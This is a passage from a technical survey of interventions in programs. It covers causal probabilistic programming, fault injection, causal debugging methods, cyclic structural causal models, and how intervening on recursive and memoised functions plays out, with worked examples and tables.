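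OmegaC's `do` operator still depends on names. In `2 * (x + 2)`, `x + 2` has no name, so `do` can't change its value. Tavares and colleagues say that reaching such values automatically would take an entirely different mechanism. For the same reason, replacing A has no effect on a predictor that contains its own copy of A's code under another name, or that runs A's text through an interpreter.

### Equivalent programs can respond differently

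The functions `late` and `early` are interchangeable until somebody intervenes, and so are many far more ordinary pieces of code. Both of these programs work out a 20% sales tax and the total that a customer pays:

```
Itemised:                  Direct:
tax = price * 0.2          tax = price * 0.2
total = price + tax        total = price * 1.2
```

Itemised and Direct give the same tax and the same total for every price. When the price is 100, the tax is 20 and the total is 120. But if we fix `tax` at 0, Itemised gives a total of 100 and Direct still gives 120. A third programmer might compute the total without a `tax` variable, and then we could not carry out this intervention.

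Running the two programs on every possible price would not reveal this difference, because the effect of an intervention depends on how a program is written as well as on what it computes. A recursive function that stores its earlier answers and one that recomputes them also give the same results but respond differently to an intervention. Neither tax program contains a mistake, but only Itemised correctly predicts what customers would pay if the government abolished the tax.

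Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, face the same problem when training neural networks to imitate causal models. In one of their examples, x1 = u1, x2 = 2·x1 + u2 and x3 = 3·x2 + u3, where the u's are background factors. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives x3 = 6·u1 + 3·u2 + u3. If every u is 1, x3 is 10 in both versions. Setting x2 to 0 lowers x3 to 1 in the original equations but leaves it at 10 in the substituted one, which doesn't contain x2. Javaloy and colleagues therefore consider network designs whose layers follow the original steps one at a time.

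Two programs can give the same probabilities under every ordinary intervention and differ only in their counterfactuals. For example, one program might draw y from a bell curve with mean a and standard deviation 1. Another might draw noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then compute y = a + noise. If a is set to the same value in both programs, y has the same probabilities in both.

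Suppose a was 0 and y came out as 2, and we ask what y would have been if a had been 1. In the first program, ChiRho's side-by-side handler makes a separate draw for the counterfactual y, which is 1 on average. In the second program, the noise doesn't depend on a, so the handler uses the same noise in both cases and the counterfactual y is exactly 3. Basis uses such rewritings, but warns that matching the observed probabilities is no reason to think a program has the right causal mechanisms.

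### Interventions on rules

ProbLog is a language in which a program consists of rules with probabilities attached, instead of instructions in a fixed order:

```
0.5 :: fire.
0.8 :: smoke :- fire.
0.2 :: smoke :- not fire.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". There is a fire with probability 0.5, and smoke is likely if there is a fire and unlikely if there isn't. To intervene on smoke, the user deletes every rule with `smoke` on its left-hand side and, to make smoke true, adds `smoke` as a fact. This doesn't change the fire rule, so the probability of fire stays at 0.5, just as it would if someone turned on a smoke machine.

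If we swap the words "fire" and "smoke" throughout the program, every combination of fire and smoke keeps the same probability, but setting smoke to true now raises the chance of fire to 80%. This matters when a computer learns the rules from data, because the data fit both programs equally well.

In *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) prove that two programs with the same probabilities give the same results under every intervention if the pattern of independence in the data determines the direction of every arrow. For example, if rain and a sprinkler are independent and each can make the grass wet, that pattern determines the direction of both arrows. The theorem covers only programs without cycles, and it assumes that the arrows account for all the independence in the data. Deterministic steps often violate that assumption,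 so the theorem is little help with programs like the two tax calculators.

Cycles cause a further difficulty. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) illustrates it with a Halloween story. Martina and Lukas ring a doorbell. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each of them, on hearing it, will answer if the other doesn't. If Anna answers, she hands over one bar of chocolate, and Martina and Lukas will each eat it if the other doesn't. If Kilian answers, they get no chocolate.

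The P-log semantics, an existing way of assigning probabilities, treats all consistent outcomes as equally likely once we know who hears the bell. If both adults hear it, there are three such outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats, or Anna answers and Lukas eats. Anna therefore answers in two of the three. Both adults hear the bell with probability 1/2, and Anna alone hears it with probability 1/6, so she answers with probability 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

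Suppose Martina decides not to eat chocolate. Only two outcomes remain when both adults hear the bell, and the probability that Anna answers falls to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/6 = 5/12. Martina's decision has changed this probability even though answering the door comes before eating in the causal order. Rückschloß and Weitkämper fix this by assigning probabilities in causal order, first to who answers and then to who eats. The probability that Anna answers is then 5/12 whatever Martina decides. They also prove that the old and new methods agree for all stratified ProbLog programs, those in which no cycle passes through a "not".

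Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, add counterfactuals by a method much like Pyro's. They delete the rules that define a variable and make every rule that uses it refer to a new, fixed copy. They prove that the answers match those of a structural causal model if the random facts always determine everything else uniquely. In their experiments, this took about 35% less time than the usual method, which makes a factual and a counterfactual copy of the program.

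### What designers now agree on

The meaning of an intervention is clearest for models without cycles. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish when, in deterministic models of this kind, replacing a variable's equation corresponds to removing the arrows into it from the causal graph. The proofs also show that a second intervention on the same variable replaces the value set by the first. Pyro's handler, however, issues a warning that a second intervention on the same name is almost certainly a mistake.

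Researchers agree less on how much of a program's inner workings should be open to intervention. *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, a January 2026 talk by Wang, Stein and colleagues, argues that causal programs must expose more than probabilistic ones, but not too much. In their Haskell version of ChiRho, the programmer who writes a model declares its intervention points. These appear in the model's type, the formal description of what it takes in and gives back, so users can find them without reading the code. This design avoids OmegaC's unusual evaluation rules, but users can intervene only at the declared points.

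In *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation*, Román (2026) builds `intervene` from ordinary probabilistic operations. The operator works on a table of probabilities and a separate causal graph and never changes a running program's stored definitions, so it is consistent with the theorem about OmegaC. In Román's example, 81.3% of patients recover with treatment A and 83.8% with treatment B, but doctors have given A mostly to patients with the harder variant of the disease. Given a graph showing that the variant influences the choice of treatment, `intervene` weights each variant by how common it is and calculates that 86.7% of all patients would recover with A and 80% with B.

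Someone who has the complete program, including its hidden variables, can make the intervention and run the program. Román's operator reports failure when the data and the graph don't determine an answer, an issue Román says earlier work on the semantics of causal programming had not explicitly addressed. In *Towards an Equational Calculus of Interventions*, Agrawal, Bao and Holtzen (2026) are looking for rules that would let programmers rewrite models with hidden variables and be sure of getting the same causal answers.

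## Fault injection and causal debugging

Most programmers work in languages without a `do` operator, but they can still change values in a running program. In fault injection, an engineer deliberately causes an error to see how the rest of the system responds. In causal debugging, the program has already failed, and the engineer changes values to find out which ones the failure depends on.

### Flipping bits

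A computer stores a number as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The number 20 is 10100, where the leftmost bit is worth 16. If a cosmic ray flips that bit, the number becomes 4. A program that next adds 5 will get 9 instead of 25, and the error will spread to anything that uses the sum. But if the program next stores 30 in the same place, the new value overwrites the error.

Engineers can't wait for cosmic rays to flip bits, so they do it themselves, often in a simulated processor. *CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that corrupts a simulated computer's main memory, cache or registers, the small stores that a processor calculates with. A bit flip happens once, and later code can undo it. A stuck-at fault permanently holds a bit at 0 or 1. The tool keeps a list of stuck bits and sets them again at intervals. If the leftmost bit in the example is stuck at 0, a program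 that stores 30 ends up with 14.

A stuck bit is close to a fixed variable in Icard's sense. However, the variable's other bits can still change, and the program might read a newly written value before the tool next resets the stuck bit. A single bit flip is more like the one-step interventions of Gladyshev and colleagues.

The damage can take several forms. The system may crash, run past its time limit, or detect an error that it can't repair. Often nothing happens, because the program never uses the corrupted bit or overwrites it first. The worst case for a bank or a hospital is what Vinciguerra and colleagues call silent data corruption, where the program finishes normally and gives a wrong answer without any warning. (Some programs compute important values twice to catch such errors.)

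Engineers now also inject faults into language models. The tool in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flips bits in a model's stored weights or in values the model has just computed, either while it processes the prompt or at a chosen step of its answer.

### Forcing a return value

Programs also have to cope when a function they call fails. Such failures can be rare, so the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, includes a way to fake them. *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains how to make a named function return an error code without doing its work. One example makes the function that opens a disk's file system return an error, and the test succeeds if mounting the disk then fails.

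The user can make every call fail, or only a percentage of calls, a limited number of them, or those from a certain part of the code. The user can also make a single call fail, which allows systematic testing. For example, a sample program repeatedly asks the kernel for a pair of connected sockets, which two programs can use to exchange data. It makes the first operation that could fail do so on the first attempt, the second on the second attempt, and so on. The first fifteen attempts fail, and the sixteenth succeeds because the request has only fifteen operations that could fail.

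Fault injection tests show whether the calling code detects an error and recovers from it. They don't explain a failure that has already happened, which is harder because the engineer doesn't know where to look.

### Cause-effect chains

*Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2002) compares a failing run of a program with a similar run that works. Its main example is a crash in GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into processor instructions). GCC crashed on one short program but worked normally when Zeller removed the characters `+1.0` from it.

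The method stops both runs at the same point and lists the variables whose values differ. It then searches for the differences that matter:

1. Copy about half of the differing values from the failing run into the working run, and let it continue.
2. If the original crash appears, search within that half. If the program works normally, search among the remaining differences.
3. If something else happens, such as a new error message, try smaller groups.
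4. Stop when removing any remaining difference would make the crash disappear.

Zeller did this at three points in GCC's run. At the start, the only difference was the name of the input file. In the middle there were 871 differences, and 44 tests reduced them to one, an extra node for an addition in the tree that GCC uses to represent the program it is compiling. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests reduced them to a single pointer, a variable that holds the location of another piece of data. This pointer made the tree loop back on itself, so GCC kept following the loop until it crashed.

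These differences form a chain from the input to the crash, but a programmer has to judge which one is the mistake. GCC should create an addition node for `+1.0`, but a loop in the tree is clearly wrong. Further searches between these two points can then find the faulty code. In GCC, the faulty code was a few lines that rewrote (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c but used the same piece of memory for both copies of c.

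Zeller tried the method at twelve points in five programs, and each search ended with a single difference. However, only GCC and a small sample program contained a fault. In the other three, Zeller traced ordinary behaviour, such as why a file comparison program had printed its results.

### Switching a branch

A variable can take billions of values, but a test such as `if c < 5` has only two outcomes. Zhang, Gupta and Gupta therefore search for a test whose reversal makes a failing program produce the right output (*Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*). Reversing a test changes which instructions run next, which can correct many values at once without anyone having to guess them.

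The method runs the failing program again and counts how often it reaches a particular test. At the chosen occurrence, it sends the program down the other branch, then removes its changes and lets the program finish normally. If the output is still wrong, it starts again with another occurrence. A run can contain hundreds of thousands of occurrences, so the method first tries those most closely connected to the wrong output. With this ordering, it needed 102 attempts for one fault in the build tool make, compared with the 155,492 it would have needed working backwards from the end of the run.

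Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 20 faults in the Unix programs flex, grep, make, bc, tar and tidy:

| | Faults | Useful switch found |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that users or researchers had reported | 12 | 9 |
| Faults planted in flex for testing | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

Fourteen of the fifteen successful searches took less than a minute. The failed searches took between four minutes and six hours because they had to try every occurrence. In two of these cases, the program calculated an output value incorrectly, which no change of branch could correct. The other three faults were too complex to correct by switching a single branch.

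The switched test was the mistake in only four cases. In one of the planted faults, flex reads `base[i+1]` where it should read `base[i]`. This leaves an old value in a table, and the program takes the wrong branch when it later tests that value. Switching the test corrects the output, and a programmer can then trace the old value back to its source.

### Replacing values

Value replacement can also help find mistakes in calculations. In *Effective and Efficient Localization of Multiple Faults Using Value Replacement*, Jeffrey, Gupta and Gupta change the values that a failing run uses at one occurrence of a statement, then let the run continue. They take the new values from other tests of the same program. If the output becomes correct, they treat the statement as suspect.

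For example, suppose a ticket program should charge the child fare up to and including age 18, but a programmer wrote `age < 18`. The program charges an 18-year-old too much. Changing the value of `age` from 18 to 12 at that line, using a value from another test, gives the right fare and points to the faulty comparison.

A correct output can also come from two errors that cancel out. If a shop adds 10 too much for delivery, lowering the price of the goods by 10 corrects the total, even though the price was right. Jeffrey and colleagues therefore rank statements by the number of failing runs that a replacement can correct, since a canceling error is less likely to work in many different runs. They report that the method located faults in a standard set of test programs much better than Tarantula, which ranks statements without changing any values. However, it was slow. One search took more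 than 14 hours, which they cut to 27 minutes by removing repeated work and running the replacements in parallel.

### Failures that come and go

Some programs fail only occasionally on the same input, often because of the timing of threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) begins by recording many successful and failed runs. It then keeps only the events that occurred in every failed run and in no successful one, such as two threads using the same variable at once or a function returning the wrong value.

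Most of these events are symptoms, so the method reruns the program while preventing a group of them. It can make one thread wait for another, slow a function down, or force a function to return the value it gave in successful runs. If the failure still occurs, none of the prevented events caused it, and neither did any later event that disappeared without being targeted.

They tried this on six applications, three of them open-source and three internal to Microsoft, with one failure in each. The method found the root cause every time. The last column gives the most runs that ordinary group testing, which ignores the order of events, might need:

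| Application | Suspicious events | Events in the causal chain | Rounds of intervention | Group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In Npgsql, which connects programs to a database, one thread increased an index while another was reading it. The second thread then tried to read past the end of a list, and the application crashed. The three Microsoft applications are a more demanding test because their developers had spent months looking for the causes without finding them. The developers confirmed the method's explanations.

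Six failures are a small sample, and the method assumes that each failure has a single root cause. If either of two events were enough to crash a program, preventing one would not stop the crash, and the method would wrongly rule out that event as a cause.

### Debugging by and of language models

By 2025, language models were using these techniques themselves. In *InspectCoder* (2025), a model repairs code using a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that its user can read and change variables. Reading variables mattered more than changing them. Changing them helped most when a bug involved complex objects and function calls, whose behaviour is hard to predict by looking. *InspectCoder* recommends using a real debugger rather than asking a model to predict what the debugger would show.

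*DoVer* (2025) applies the same idea to failures in teams of language-model agents. It proposes a step at which the team went wrong, edits that step, and reruns only the steps after it. If the team now succeeds, this supports the proposed explanation. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt might succeed without any edit. Fariha and colleagues face a similar problem with thread timing, so they run a program several times under the same intervention.

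### States that no ordinary run reaches

All these methods can put a program into a state it could never reach by itself. Suppose a program stores a list of three names and, separately, their count, 3. If an engineer changes the count to 5, the program may crash while looking for a fourth name. The change caused the crash, but the crash may have nothing to do with the bug the engineer is looking for.

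Zeller encountered this problem immediately. When he copied 436 variables between two runs of GCC, it stopped and reported inconsistent data. Copying a pointer could crash it immediately, because a memory address from one run might be invalid in another. Switching branches can cause a similar problem. For example, if a loop adds 1 to `i` until `i` equals 1,000, and the test is forced the wrong way at 1,000, `i` moves on to 1,001 and the loop never ends.

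Zeller, Jeffrey and colleagues, and Fariha and colleagues all use values from real runs. This avoids absurd values, but a combination of real values can still be impossible. For example, a count of 5 might come from a run whose list had five names and be copied into a run whose list has a different length. Zeller acknowledges this and suggests that copying related variables together would make a consistent state more likely. For pointers, Zeller's tool copies the structure of the data but not the raw addresses.

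Zeller's other safeguard is to judge results strictly. A test counts as reproducing the GCC crash only if GCC crashes at the same instruction after the same series of function calls. Any new kind of failure counts as unresolved. Zhang and colleagues similarly abandon runs that go on too long, and they don't count a switch as a success if it merely makes the program skip the instruction that crashed. These checks remove most of the obvious accidents, but they can't detect an impossible state that happens to produce the expected result.

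Engineers can also avoid risky changes. Fariha and colleagues compare a function that looks up the average salary with one that updates a salary. Forcing the lookup to return 50 is safe if 50 was the answer in successful runs, but forcing the update to return "OK" is unsafe because the rest of the program will run as if the salary had changed. They therefore force return values only for functions that developers have marked as changing nothing else. As a result, the method may have to leave out the true root cause and identify a related event instead.

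The Linux kernel documentation has similar rules. A function is suitable for injected errors only if its callers check for errors and the function changes no state before the first point where it can return an error. An injected failure then leaves the kernel in much the same state as a real one would.

### Choosing which call to change

Putting a program in an unreachable state isn't always a mistake. In the prediction program, making only the second call to A() return 2 has the same effect as fixing `a` to 2, and the forecast then differs from the choice, although the two match in every ordinary run. This would be a strange test for somebody looking for a bug in P(), but it is the comparison a causal decision theorist wants.

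The result does not depend on who is right about Newcomb's problem. The engineer has to specify which call to change and what it should return, and the program determines the rest. Zhang and colleagues reverse only one outcome of a test in each run because the test's other outcomes in that run may be correct. Fariha and colleagues treat repeated calls to a function as separate events when looking for causes. With both methods, an engineer can measure the effects of changing one instance without deciding what the function "would have" returned at any other.

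## Cycles and recursion

The word "recursive" has almost opposite meanings in programming and statistics. In programming, a recursive function calls itself. In statistics, a recursive structural model has no cycles, so no variable influences itself, even indirectly. A model with feedback is called "non-recursive". Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, mostly use the clearer terms "acyclic" and "cyclic".

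Interventions can go wrong in cyclic models in ways that are impossible in acyclic ones. Most recursive functions don't cause these problems, even though their definitions refer to themselves.

### Interventions on cyclic models

Cycles usually enter a model when the modeller leaves out time. The price of wheat affects how much farmers plant, and the harvest affects the next price. Each effect comes after its cause, but a model with one variable for price and one for supply has an arrow in each direction between them.

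An acyclic model with finitely many variables always has exactly one solution, because we can compute the variables in order. A cyclic model may have many:

```
X = Y
Y = X
```

Any two equal numbers solve these equations. Fixing X at 3 removes the first equation, and the second then gives Y = 3, so the intervention selects one solution.

Suppose X and Y can only be 0 or 1, and change the first equation to X = 1 − Y. If Y is 0, then X must be 1, but Y = X then makes Y equal 1. Starting with Y at 1 fails in the same way, so there is no solution. Fixing X at 1 removes the conflict and leaves Y = 1.

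An intervention can also remove a solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example that looks like this without its background factors:

```
X = Y
Y = X + Z
Z = -X
```

The only solution has all three variables at 0. If we fix Z at 1, the first two equations become X = Y and Y = X + 1, which contradict each other. If we then also fix Y at 1, the system has a solution again, with X = 1.

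Many cycles cause no trouble. In an example from Halpern, X = Y and Y = −X, and each variable can be −1, 0 or 1. The only solution is X = Y = 0, and fixing either variable also leaves exactly one solution.

### Solvability

Bongers and colleagues' 2021 paper explains these differences by looking at parts of a model. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of its variables if the equations for that set have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables take. (The definition allows exceptions for background values that have zero probability.)

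In the last example with three variables, the whole set is uniquely solvable, but X and Y alone are not. Their equations have no solution if Z is 1 and infinitely many if Z is 0. Fixing Z to either value removes the third equation and leaves only these two, so the model no longer has a unique solution. In the binary example, X and Y together have no solution, but each has exactly one value once we know the other, so fixing either of them gives a unique solution.

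Suppose a set of variables is uniquely solvable. If an intervention fixes every outside variable that feeds into the set and leaves the set unchanged, the set has exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if every set of its variables is uniquely solvable. A simple model has one solution under every intervention, and the altered model is also simple. All acyclic models are simple, and so are some cyclic ones.

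The condition is stricter than it looks. Take these two equations, in which V and W are other variables in the model and e1 and e2 are background factors:

```
X = V * Y + e1
Y = W * X + e2
```

The equations have exactly one solution unless V × W = 1. If V and W are drawn at random from normal distributions, the probability that their product is exactly 1 is zero. But an intervention can still set both to 1, and then the equations have a solution only if e1 + e2 = 0, which almost never happens. Bongers and colleagues describe this model as uniquely solvable for every set of variables, but by their own definition it isn't.

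### Several solutions or none

Halpern keeps the models that aren't uniquely solvable and distinguishes what is true in every solution from what is true in at least one. If X and Y are binary and the equations are X = Y and Y = X, there are two solutions, one where both variables are 0 and one where both are 1. "X is 0 or X is 1" is true in both solutions, but "X is 0" and "X is 1" are each true in only one. If there are no solutions, every statement counts as true in all of them, as with a program that never halts.

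*Causes and Explanations* uses the same distinction to extend a definition of what caused a particular event. Changing the supposed cause must change the event in at least one solution, but where the definition requires the event to persist, it must persist in every solution. The extended definition had not been checked against examples, partly because the standard examples have no cycles.

None of this determines which solution would come about. Halpern suggests two ways to understand a cyclic model, and they can give different answers. Its solutions might be equilibria, as with supply and demand or populations of rabbits and wolves, or its equations might be shorthand for a process in which each variable depends on earlier values of the others.

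### Equations and runs

The equations X = 2Y − 1 and Y = X have one solution, with both variables at 1. A program could also use them as instructions:

```
X = 0
Y = 0
repeat forever:
    X = 2 * Y - 1
    Y = X
```

Both variables are −1 after the first round, then −3, −7 and −15, so their distance from 1 doubles each round. If both started at exactly 1, they would stay there, but if they started at 1.001, they would grow without limit.

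If a loop like this settles down, its final values must solve the equations, because another round leaves them unchanged. But the loop may never reach a solution even when one exists. If the equations have no solution, the loop keeps running without settling. For example, with X = 1 − Y and Y = X, both variables switch between 1 and 0 forever.

Icard contrasts structural equations, which describe, with programs, which simulate. The program about Alf's neighbours has a cycle in its causal graph, from B to E to C to D and back to B, but it halts after four lines because each line runs only once.

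Equations and a loop can give the same result under an intervention even when their results differ without one. If we fix X at 5 in the loop above, Y becomes 5 in the first round and stays there. The equations also give Y = 5.

### When an equilibrium model gets an intervention right

*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) gives a condition under which fixing a variable in a running process always leads to the same result as applying the do-operation to that variable's equilibrium equation. Each variable has an equation for how fast it changes, and setting that rate to zero gives its equilibrium equation. If the process with one variable fixed settles at the same point from every starting state, that point is the only solution to the equilibrium equations after the do-operation.

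The modeller must remember which equation belongs to which variable. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) stresses that equilibrium equations without such labels lose information about interventions. For example, we can rearrange X = 2Y − 1 into an equation for Y, Y = (X + 1)/2, and use X = Y as the equation for X. The solution is still X = Y = 1, but fixing X at 5 now makes Y equal 3 instead of 5, and repeated updating from 0 moves towards 1 instead of away from it.

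*From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to interventions that vary over time, under which the system may keep changing instead of coming to rest.

Even correctly labelled equations can leave something out. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) uses the example of a common chemical reaction in which an enzyme E binds to a substance S to form a complex C, which then breaks up into a product and the free enzyme. New S flows in at a constant rate, and the product flows out.

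If all the rate constants are 1, the equilibrium equations for S, E and C reduce to C = 1 and S × E = 2, which have infinitely many solutions. The reaction reaches only one of them, because each enzyme molecule is either free or bound and so E + C never changes. If this total is 2, E ends at 1 and S at 2. If it is 3, E ends at 2 and S at 1.

Interventions change what depends on the starting amounts:

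| | Total enzyme 2 | Total enzyme 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | S = 2, E = 1, C = 1 | S = 1, E = 2, C = 1 |
| S fixed at 2 | E = 1, C = 1 | E = 1.5, C = 1.5 |
| E fixed at 2 | S = 1, C = 1 | S = 1, C = 1 |

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model with these variables and the product can give all the right answers. Fixing every variable but one determines the structural equation for the remaining one. None of these equations includes the starting amounts, so together they can't determine which equilibrium the reaction reaches.

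### Models that go beyond structural equations

Blom and colleagues' solution is the causal constraints model, which lists, for each equation, the interventions under which it holds. The equation E + C = 3 holds unless somebody fixes E or C. Similarly, supply equals demand unless somebody fixes the price. For example, if the government caps rents, landlords may offer fewer flats than people want.

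Some constraints hold under every intervention. For example, the pressure of a gas in a rigid, sealed container is proportional to its temperature. A structural causal model would need one equation for pressure and another for temperature, so fixing both variables would remove both equations and allow a combination that no gas can have. A constraints model has no solution for such a combination. This helps with the problem Zeller met when copying variables between runs, where an intervention can create a state that makes no sense.

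Constraints models can also represent systems that never settle. In a standard model of wolves and deer, the two populations rise and fall forever unless they start exactly at a balance point. The structural equations give the balance point as a solution whatever the starting populations are. A constraints model adds a constraint that takes account of the starting populations, so it correctly has no solution unless they start at the balance point.

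Peters and Halpern drop the equations. Their generalized structural equation model can be any rule that gives a set of outcomes for each intervention and setting of the background factors, as long as the variables fixed by the intervention keep their assigned values. They prove that these models can represent exactly the same cases as causal constraints models.

They designed them partly for systems that change continuously. In such a system, no state comes immediately before another, so no equation can compute each state from the previous one. In one of their examples, the capacitor in an electrical circuit breaks if its charge goes above 6, which will happen just after time 4 without intervention. Setting the charge to 0 at time 4 only delays the break, but setting the current to 0 at time 4, or holding it at 0 from time 3 to time 4, prevents it.

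This generality has drawbacks. The models have no causal graph, so graph-based methods don't apply to them. A rule that simply lists the result of each intervention also gives little help in predicting the result of a new one. Blom and colleagues' general existence proof has the same weakness, because it builds a model with a separate constraint for each set of variables that somebody might fix.

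### Recursive functions

The Fibonacci numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A recursive function can compute them:

```
function fib(n):
    if n is 0 then return 0
    if n is 1 then return 1
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The definition of `fib` mentions `fib`, which looks like a cycle. It disappears if we give the function's value for each input a variable of its own:

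```
F0 = 0
F1 = 1
F2 = F1 + F0
F3 = F2 + F1
F4 = F3 + F2
...
```

Each variable depends only on those with lower numbers, so this recursive function corresponds to a model that is also recursive in the statisticians' sense. There are infinitely many variables, but every chain of dependence eventually reaches F0 or F1. Peters and Halpern point out that this guarantees exactly one solution. The system also has the kind of causal order that Ibeling and Icard require when they match programs with equations.

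Intervening on one of these variables is an ordinary do-operation. Fixing F2 at 10 makes F3 equal 11, F4 equal 21 and F5 equal 32.

### Least fixed points

Some recursive functions never reach a final case like `fib(0)`:

```
function g(n):
    return g(n + 1)
```

The matching equations, G0 = G1, G1 = G2 and so on, form the same kind of endless chain as Peters and Halpern's earlier example, so they have many solutions. But `g(0)` calls `g(1)`, which calls `g(2)`, and so on, so `g(0)` never returns. The equations need some way to represent a call that never returns.

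Computer scientists usually add an extra value, "undefined", for calls that never return. They then pick out one solution, called the least fixed point, as follows:

1. Make a table with an entry for every input, and mark each entry as undefined.
2. Work out every entry again from the function's definition, using the values already in the table. If an entry needs a value that is still undefined, it stays undefined.
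3. Repeat the second step without end, and keep every value that appears.

For `fib`, the first round fills in `fib(0)` and `fib(1)`, the second adds `fib(2)`, the third adds `fib(3)`, and so on. For `g`, no round fills in anything, so every entry stays undefined.

The resulting table is a fixed point because another round wouldn't change it. It is the least one because every other fixed point contains all of its values. For `g`, a table with 7 in every entry is also a fixed point, but nothing in the program produces those 7s.

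The method works because filling in more entries never changes an entry that already has a value. A function that returned 1 whenever some other call ran forever would break this rule, but no program can return a value after waiting forever for a call to finish.

We can intervene by replacing the definition for one input with a constant. If we set `g(3)` to 7, then `g(2)`, `g(1)` and `g(0)` are also 7, while `g(4)` and all later values remain undefined. A computer would give the same results if every call to `g(3)` returned 7. The intervention makes some calls finish that would otherwise run forever.

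An intervention can also make a terminating program run forever. Suppose `h(0)` returns 0, and for any larger n, `h(n)` returns 0 if `h(n - 1)` is 0 and otherwise calls `h(n)` again. Without an intervention, every call returns 0. But if we fix `h(2)` at 1, `h(3)` calls itself forever.

We can now compare three ways of reading the cyclic pairs from earlier. In the last column, X and Y are functions, and each has to call the other to get its value:

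| | Solutions of the equations | Repeated updating from 0 | Functions that call each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = Y, Y = X | Any two equal values | Stays at 0 | Never return |
| X = 1 − Y, Y = X (binary) | None | Switches between 1 and 0 | Never return |
| X = 2Y − 1, Y = X | Both 1 | Goes to minus infinity | Never return |
| Any of these with X fixed at 1 | Both 1 | Both 1 | Both 1 |

The readings disagree about all three pairs before any intervention, but fixing X breaks the cycle and makes them agree. An agent and a predictor that each begin by simulating the other belong in the last column. Neither would return an answer unless something broke the cycle.

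### One value, several calls

The system of equations for `fib` has only one variable for `fib(2)`, but a run may compute `fib(2)` many times. To compute `fib(5)`, the program calls `fib(4)` and `fib(3)`. Then `fib(4)` calls `fib(3)` again and `fib(2)` once, and each of the two calls to `fib(3)` also calls `fib(2)` once. The three calls to `fib(2)` each return 1 and add 1 to the final answer of 5.

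If an engineer makes any one of these calls return 10, the answer rises by 9, from 5 to 14. If all three return 10, the answer rises by 27, from 5 to 32, the same result as fixing F2 at 10.

No intervention on F2 alone corresponds to changing a single call, so a modeller who wants to represent that change needs a separate variable for each call. The three variables for `fib(2)` are equal in every ordinary run, but an intervention on one of them makes them differ, much as fixing `a` in the prediction program makes the choice differ from the forecast.

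Programmers often avoid the repeated work by storing each result the first time the program computes it. The program then carries out the work of `fib(2)` once and looks up the answer whenever it needs it again. Changing one event can now have the same effect as changing every call, but the timing matters:

| Version of the program | Change | fib(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Without storage | None | 5 |
| Without storage | One call to `fib(2)` returns 10 | 14 |
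| Without storage | All three calls return 10 | 32 |
| With storage | First result becomes 10 before the program stores it | 32 |
| With storage | First call returns 10, but the program stores 1 | 23 |
| With storage | Stored result becomes 10 after `fib(3)` has used it | 14 |

In the fifth row, the first calculation of `fib(3)` uses the 10 and gives 11, which the program stores and later reuses. But when `fib(4)` looks up `fib(2)`, it gets 1, so `fib(4)` is 12 and the final answer is 12 + 11 = 23.

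A program can also compute the same number without any recursive calls:

```
a = 0
b = 1
repeat 4 times:
    a, b = b, a + b
return b
```

Each repetition of the loop moves the old value of `b` into `a` and puts the sum of the two old values into `b`. After the first repetition, `b` holds `fib(2)`. If an engineer changes `b` to 10 at that point and then lets the program overwrite it as usual, the program returns 32. If the engineer instead fixes `b` at 10 for the whole run, the program returns 10, because `b` also has to hold `fib(3)`, `fib(4)` and `fib(5)`. To change `fib(2)` here, the engineer must know which variable holds it and when.

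## Recomputation that reveals an overwritten value

The recursive version of `fib` computes `fib(2)` three times on the way to `fib(5)`, but it never compares the results, so an engineer can change one of them and the program carries on regardless. A program that does compare its results can react to the change. In the prediction program, one extra line is enough:

```
1  function A():  return 1
2  function P():  return A()
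3  forecast = P()
4  if forecast is 1 then box = 1000000
5  otherwise box = 0
6  a = A()
7  if A() is not equal to a then return 0
8  if a is 2 then return box + 1000
9  otherwise return box
```

Line 7 has no effect in an ordinary run, because A() returns 1 both times. Without line 7, fixing `a` to 2 made the program return 1,001,000. With it, the program returns 0, because line 7 calls A() again and the result, 1, doesn't match the 2 in `a`. Overriding A() to return 2 passes the check, because the override changes the calls on both line 6 and line 7.

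The override fails too if the check has its own code. Suppose a programmer adds a function B() that also returns 1, and line 7 calls B() instead of A():

| | No check | Check calls A() | Check calls B() |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched run | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| `a` fixed to 2 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A() overridden to return 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A() and B() both overridden to return 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

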